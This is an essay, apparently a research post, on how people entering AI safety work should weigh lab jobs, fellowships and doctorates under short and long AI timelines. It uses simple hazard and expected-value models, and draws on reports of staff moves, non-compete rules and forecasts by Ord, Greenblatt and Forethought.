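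In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he is almost speechless at how short the 14-day wait is. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous stage, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

The wait may help alignment researchers more than its length suggests. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei's hope that people will get longer to examine each new model before it helps to build its successor. The ban covers only capabilities research, so alignment researchers could use the new model at once. Working through 48-hour runs like those in the August study one after another, a team could complete seven in 14 days or 30 in 60 days.

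But a wait doesn't require anyone to check anything, so a lab could leave the new model to do alignment research unsupervised for 60 days and still obey the rule. Amodei's other proposals would do more to keep people involved, especially the one requiring labs to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Many of the checking jobs would then be with the evaluators, not the labs.

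Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. Such a slowdown would help newcomers far more than a 60-day wait, but Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### The chance of arriving in time

A simple model shows how much a late start costs. Suppose the directing period has begun and ends at a constant rate *h* per year, so that it lasts 1/*h* years on average. The chance that it is still going after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). For someone who needs *a* years to reach a useful post,

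chance of arriving in time = e^(−*ha*)

Adding up the chance that the period is still going at every moment after the person arrives gives the average time they can spend directing research:

expected time in post = e^(−*ha*) ÷ *h*

This average counts people who arrive too late as spending no time in the job. If *h* is 0.25, the period lasts four years on average. Someone who trains for two years has a 61% chance of arriving in time and an expected 2.4 years in the job, while someone who trains for six months has an 88% chance and an expected 3.5 years.

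The table compares several routes. Their lengths are rough guesses that include time spent applying and getting hired, and each row assumes that the person gets in. The last two columns use *h* = 1, which is closer to what the shortest forecasts would imply if hand-off soon followed automation.

| Route | Time to a useful post | Chance, *h* = 0.25 | Expected time in post | Chance, *h* = 1 | Expected time in post |
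|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move within a lab | 1 month | 98% | 3.9 years | 92% | 11 months |
| Experienced software engineer hired directly | 6 months | 88% | 3.5 years | 61% | 7 months |
| Fellowship, then a job | 1 year | 78% | 3.1 years | 37% | 4 months |
| Graduate who needs two years of training | 2 years | 61% | 2.4 years | 14% | 7 weeks |
| Doctorate | 5 years | 29% | 1.1 years | 0.7% | 2.5 days |

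The period's starting date matters too. If agents won't do most alignment research for another year, and the period can't end before it begins, a newcomer misses none of it during the first year of training. At *h* = 0.25, the two-year route then gives a 78% chance of arriving in time and an expected 3.1 years of directing the work. A 126-day delay from a waiting period would help less. If it moved hand-off back by the same amount, the original 61% chance would rise to about 66%.

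A constant rate is also unrealistic, because the risk of hand-off probably grows as agents improve. Long training looks worse if the period ends on a fixed date. If the period lasts exactly three years, someone who trains for two years gets one year in post, whereas the constant-rate formula with the same average length would give them about a year and a half.

Training longer can still be the right choice if it makes someone much better at the job. Another year of training is worthwhile when it multiplies the person's value per year on the job by more than e^*h*. At *h* = 0.25, the year has to make them 28% more valuable, which good training might well do, but at *h* = 1 the figure rises to 172%. The rule doesn't apply to someone whose poor judgement would make the research worse, because starting earlier only gives that person more time to do damage.

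### Comparing the routes

Moving within a lab is the fastest route. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that dozens of technical staff at Anthropic have recently moved from core capability teams to alignment, security or safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following, including several of the most senior capabilities leads.

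This is mixed news for outsiders. Anthropic evidently thinks experienced AI researchers and engineers can contribute to safety without several years of retraining. But its own staff already know its systems, and some have far more standing in the company than a newcomer would. A lab that can fill safety posts from within has less need to wait for someone to finish a fellowship. Constantin's figures don't show how many of the staff went to alignment.

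Someone could take a capabilities job hoping to move to safety work later, but they might spend years making models stronger before a safety post opened. 80,000 Hours advises most people against taking capabilities jobs.

Software engineers outside the labs also have useful skills, but agents are taking over much of the coding that used to make them valuable to research teams. The shorter route makes most sense for engineers who have also learned to critique experiments. At least one applicant got into an OpenAI safety fellowship with no machine-learning experience on their résumé, so a lack of formal background doesn't always rule someone out.

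Fellowships take only a few months, but getting into one can take much longer. MATS accepted about one in 18 applicants for summer 2026. Even if it runs three programmes a year, as it plans to, each rejection would delay an applicant by at least four months. Each four-month delay would reduce the expected time in post by 8% at *h* = 0.25 and by 28% at *h* = 1.

A doctorate does very badly in the table, partly because the table counts nothing until the student graduates. But a student can direct agents on open models during the first year, publish the results and leave if a good job comes up. Starting a doctorate to reach a lab five years later is a poor bet if timelines are short, but staying in one that already provides compute, a good supervisor and freedom to work on alignment may be sensible. Benjamin Todd's advice to plan over at least five or ten years is another reason not to abandon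 existing plans because of one forecast.

### Learning to direct agents

Whether newcomers can arrive in time depends largely on whether they can learn to direct agents without years of hands-on research. Anthropic fellows worked on the April and August studies, which shows that directing agents doesn't require a senior post, but the fellows may already have had years of research experience.

Agents make some kinds of practice much faster. A student who runs five agents for two days can test about 150 methods, predict whether each will succeed, and check how often the predictions were right. Few people could get that much feedback by coding each experiment themselves. A student could also plant errors in an agent's work to find out which ones they miss when reviewing it.

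On fuzzy tasks, nobody provides the right answer two days later. People have traditionally learned to distrust results by producing a few bad ones and slowly finding out why they were wrong, often with a senior colleague's help. Someone whose agents fix every broken experiment may never learn to recognise one. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed were useful, so designing good ones is probably among the better skills for a newcomer to practise. That skill also depends on knowing how experiments mislead people.

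Experience may not teach this reliably either. The safety researchers who judged proposals for the TASTE benchmark at first agreed at a rate close to chance. That makes it harder to argue that a newcomer needs years of experience, though it doesn't show that experience is useless.

A lab could test this with the hidden-error exercise that Bowkis and colleagues proposed. It would compare people who had spent six months directing agents with people who had spent several years doing research by hand, and give both groups the same AI help. If the first group found nearly as many errors as the second, the case for the longer routes would be weak. If it found far fewer, labs that want good checkers in 2028 would need to have started training them already.

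## How the career choice turns out if timelines are long

Someone who hurries into a lab gives up things such as a doctorate or a research programme of their own. Premise 7 is that the choice will still have been tolerable if timelines turn out to be long. It should leave the person able to do useful work for another ten or twenty years, even if another choice would have been better.

A researcher might abandon a doctorate after two years, join a frontier lab in early 2027 and direct agents that try to make models less deceptive. If AI still can't do most research in 2037, how well the choice has turned out for them depends on why AI has taken so long.

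### Three kinds of long timeline

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research non-profit Forethought, describes a scenario in which AI doesn't fully take over AI research until 2035, possibly after a brief "AI winter" when today's methods reach their limits. A winter could crash the valuations of today's leading companies, and others could overtake them. Someone working at a leading company could then lose their job and most of the value of their shares.

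The insider's access would also be less valuable. In 2026, open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, so they would probably catch up once progress at the frontier stopped. The research might keep its value longer, because a way to make a model honest stays useful as long as people use that model. But if progress resumed with a very different kind of AI, the insider might have to start again.

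Alternatively, agents might become excellent at scorable problems but stay bad at fuzzy tasks for a decade. This would suit the insider best, since the job that the career argument describes would last ten years. Someone who arrived six months after it began would have nine and a half years in it, while someone who first spent five years on a doctorate would have five. The doctorate would have to make each year of work 1.9 times as valuable to make up for the late start. It might, because many other people would learn to direct agents in ten years, and a lab could easily replace someone with ordinary judgement.

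That period could last less than a decade, though. Carlsmith points out that a lot of capabilities research consists of raising a measurable score, which is what agents do best. Agents could keep producing stronger AI until a new model could do the fuzzy tasks too.

Laws or an international agreement might also have slowed development. A lab that couldn't train larger models would need fewer people to make its models more powerful, but it might keep its safety staff, especially if the law required evidence that existing models were safe. Governments and outside evaluators would want to hire people who understood frontier training, though 80,000 Hours warns that they may worry about a candidate's past at a lab, particularly if the candidate still owns shares in it. Alignment research would benefit most, because people would have years to check results that a lab in a race might have accepted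 within days.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Broad timelines* (2026) that by 2035 different companies may lead the field, unemployment may be in double digits and China may be ahead in chips. He thinks people who take long timelines seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever runs companies and governments today. An insider who has spent years winning the trust of a lab's executives may find that those executives no longer have much influence.

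### What lasts and what doesn't

80,000 Hours considers the skills, contacts and credentials people gain at a frontier lab among the best available for working in AI safety. These matter most early in a career, when someone has many years left to use them. Long timelines therefore make them a stronger reason to take a lab job, but weaken the reasons to hurry.

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each thing would last.

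| What the insider has | How well it lasts | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with large models | Well, unless a different kind of AI replaces them | Working on several generations of models |
| Research judgement | Very well, if it is any good | Writing down predictions and checking them |
| Colleagues | Well, because many move to other organisations | Keeping friends outside the company |
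| Savings | Well, if they aren't mostly company shares | Selling some shares when the company allows it |
| Methods tied to one company's systems | Badly | Testing them on open models too |
| Unpublished work | Badly, because outsiders can't judge it | Agreeing in advance what the researcher may publish |
| Habits suited to haste | Badly | Keeping one slow project going |
| An unfinished doctorate | Depends on whether the university will take them back | Taking leave instead of withdrawing |

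Savings can pay for the next career move. At $60,000 a year, $300,000 would support someone for five years, which is long enough to finish a doctorate. But in an AI winter, the lab's shares could crash just as it cut staff, so an employee who had kept all their savings in shares could lose them and their income at the same time. High pay can also make it harder to leave. 80,000 Hours says that some people stay after they think they should go, partly because companies often structure pay to reward staying. It advises lab employees to keep part of their finances, and some of the people who influence their thinking, outside the company.

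A company can also end a line of research that has gone well. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 13 of the 29 authors on the paper for AlphaFold2, a system that predicts protein shapes, have left DeepMind. The company had reassigned most of the 29 within about a year, some to work related to its Gemini models. The project won a share of a Nobel Prize, so an insider shouldn't assume that good results will protect a ten-year research plan.

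DeepMind has also held back some strategically sensitive papers for six months, a delay that would hardly matter over a long career. Work that a company never releases is a bigger problem, because universities and funders can't credit a researcher for results they aren't allowed to see.

### Where people go when they leave a lab

Many people don't stay long at frontier labs. Fortune (2025), citing the venture capital firm SignalFire, reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%.

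Most people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined one of three rivals: 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the data company Zeki, reported by Nolan. People can also return to a lab they left. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left the start-up she had co-founded and, according to The Information, rejoined OpenAI within days.

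These figures cover researchers and engineers in general. Safety researchers may be more willing to move to a non-profit, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic for METR. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and now works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project. He told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 OpenAI employees working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people in general) were still there that August. Someone with a long career in safety can therefore spend only a short time at one lab. There is much better evidence that people can move between labs than that they can return to a university after ten years.

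### What their contracts allow

DeepMind has used non-compete clauses to keep some departing staff from joining rivals for months. Some senior researchers can't work for a competitor for a year after leaving, though they are paid during this "garden leave", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google called the clauses standard.

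A year's wait is much more harmful if timelines are short. In the constant-rate model, it reduces the expected time in the role by 22% if the directing period lasts four years on average, and by 63% if it lasts one. A year is 5% of a twenty-year career, and the company pays for it.

The rules also depend on where someone works. California doesn't enforce non-competes (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*). In Britain, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff organised an open letter against them, signed by 20 founders. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans for a law against them in October (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). In *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, Ward-Brennan (2026) expects firms to respond with more garden leave.

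Restrictions on speech could last longer. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or even reveal that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. Leavers who refused to sign, as Kokotajlo did, could have lost shares worth millions, though The Decoder reports that OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's shares for refusing.

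Current staff also face limits on what they can publish. Miles Brundage, one of the last of OpenAI's early safety staff, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. An applicant who may want an independent career later should read the publication and exit terms before accepting an offer.

### How earlier bets on short timelines turned out

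Before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant roughly ten to twenty years, according to an essay by Helen Toner that Ord cites. Someone who changed careers in 2016 because they expected short timelines in that sense was preparing for what people now call long timelines, and the decision looks sensible today.

More recent bets have been bolder. *College life with short AGI timelines* describes a Harvard graduate whose median estimate of the time until AGI fell from 20 years at the start of university to three by the final year, and has since risen to five. The graduate avoided nearly all time-consuming courses and designed a major that freed hundreds of hours for AI safety work. They now think they "overcorrected by a bit" and regret not taking more advanced statistics, which would have helped in their current work.

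By the same account, about ten students in Boston have dropped out or taken leave over three years because of AGI. When friends considered it, the graduate asked, "Drop out to do what?" A full-time safety job was a good answer, but studying alone while looking for a job was not, because a student can do that without leaving a gap on their résumé. According to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023, left because she feared AGI might kill her before she graduated, and now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety.

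One reader of the Harvard essay favoured the opposite approach, reasoning that if most of a person's value comes from a few outstanding results, spending half their time on obscure theory might be worthwhile even in a short career.

Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, in case AGI arrived first, but the book came out in time and led many people to work on those risks. He then decided it was too late to write another, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value.

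These stories suggest that moderate haste does little harm and that people can underestimate how much time is left. They are weak evidence, because people whose gamble failed are less likely to write about it. The recent graduates also haven't yet lived through ten years of slow progress, so nobody knows how much their choices would harm them if that happened.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the lab route is worth 10 if timelines are short and 5 if they are long. A slower independent route, such as finishing the doctorate and building a research group, is worth 4 if they are short and 8 if they are long. If *p* is the chance of short timelines, the expected values are

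lab = 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 5*p*

independent = 4*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 4*p*

The lab route is better when *p* is more than one third. More generally,

threshold = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the lab route's advantage if timelines are short (here 6) and *b* is the independent route's advantage if they are long (here 3). The table changes some of the values.

| Situation | Lab, short | Independent, short | Lab, long | Independent, long | Lab is better above |
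|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 10 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 33% |
| Insider can switch later | 10 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 14% |
| Leaving the lab is costly | 10 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 45% |
| Outsider can join a lab later | 10 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 50% |
| Both can switch | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 25% |
| Insider has little influence | 6 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 60% |

Being able to switch routes easily affects the choice as much as a large disagreement about timelines would. Ord's one in five is below the original threshold, so he would favour the independent route, but he would favour the lab if only the insider could switch easily. In a reply to Ord, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at about 50%. That estimate favours the lab with the original values, but it makes the routes equal if only the outsider can switch easily, and it favours the independent route if the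 insider has little influence. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts are of different milestones and the calculation ignores timelines of five to ten years.

Switching is also harder than the table implies, because the insider has to notice that timelines are long. Ord expects uncertainty about timelines to last until transformative AI is nearly here. An insider could always find a reason to stay one more year, so it may help to decide in advance what evidence would justify leaving.

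The value of 5 for an insider in a long timeline averages over very different cases. It could be the average of 2 if progress stalls, 9 if agents can't do fuzzy tasks, and 4 if the law slows development, with each equally likely. If the fuzzy-task case were as likely as the other two combined, the average would be 6 and the threshold would fall to 25%. Someone who expects a long timeline because agents can't do fuzzy tasks has a much better case for joining a lab than someone who expects a stall.

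### Which timelines to plan for

Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines even though long ones are possible. His reasons are that fewer people are working on the problem now than would be later, that plans are easier to make for a world like today's, and that there is more to gain where the risk is greater. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if timelines are long, more so than work aimed at long timelines would if they are short.

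This is a good argument, but it's easy to count twice. If a person's work matters more when timelines are short, the 10 in the calculation should already reflect that. Raising *p* as well would exaggerate the case for the lab.

Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time even after they allow for AI timelines. His examples include finishing a doctorate, founding a research field and rising through a large organisation. A lab career can therefore be a long-term project too, if the lab survives.

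Forethought agrees with Greenblatt about some people. It estimates that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 instead of 2027, because the future would probably go better in other ways. Focusing on the 2027 scenario is therefore justified only for people who could reduce takeover risk by correspondingly more in that scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once may well be able to do so, but a student who needs two more years of training isn't in that group.

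Longer timelines also give the field time to grow. Forethought says the effective altruism community, which supplies many AI safety researchers and much of their funding, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after ten years. One more researcher would then matter less, but someone who had spent the decade training others could take credit for part of that growth.

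The two kinds of advice conflict least for someone who can take leave from a doctorate, publish some of the work they do at a lab and return if progress slows, and most for someone who would have to abandon a line of research that nobody else is pursuing.
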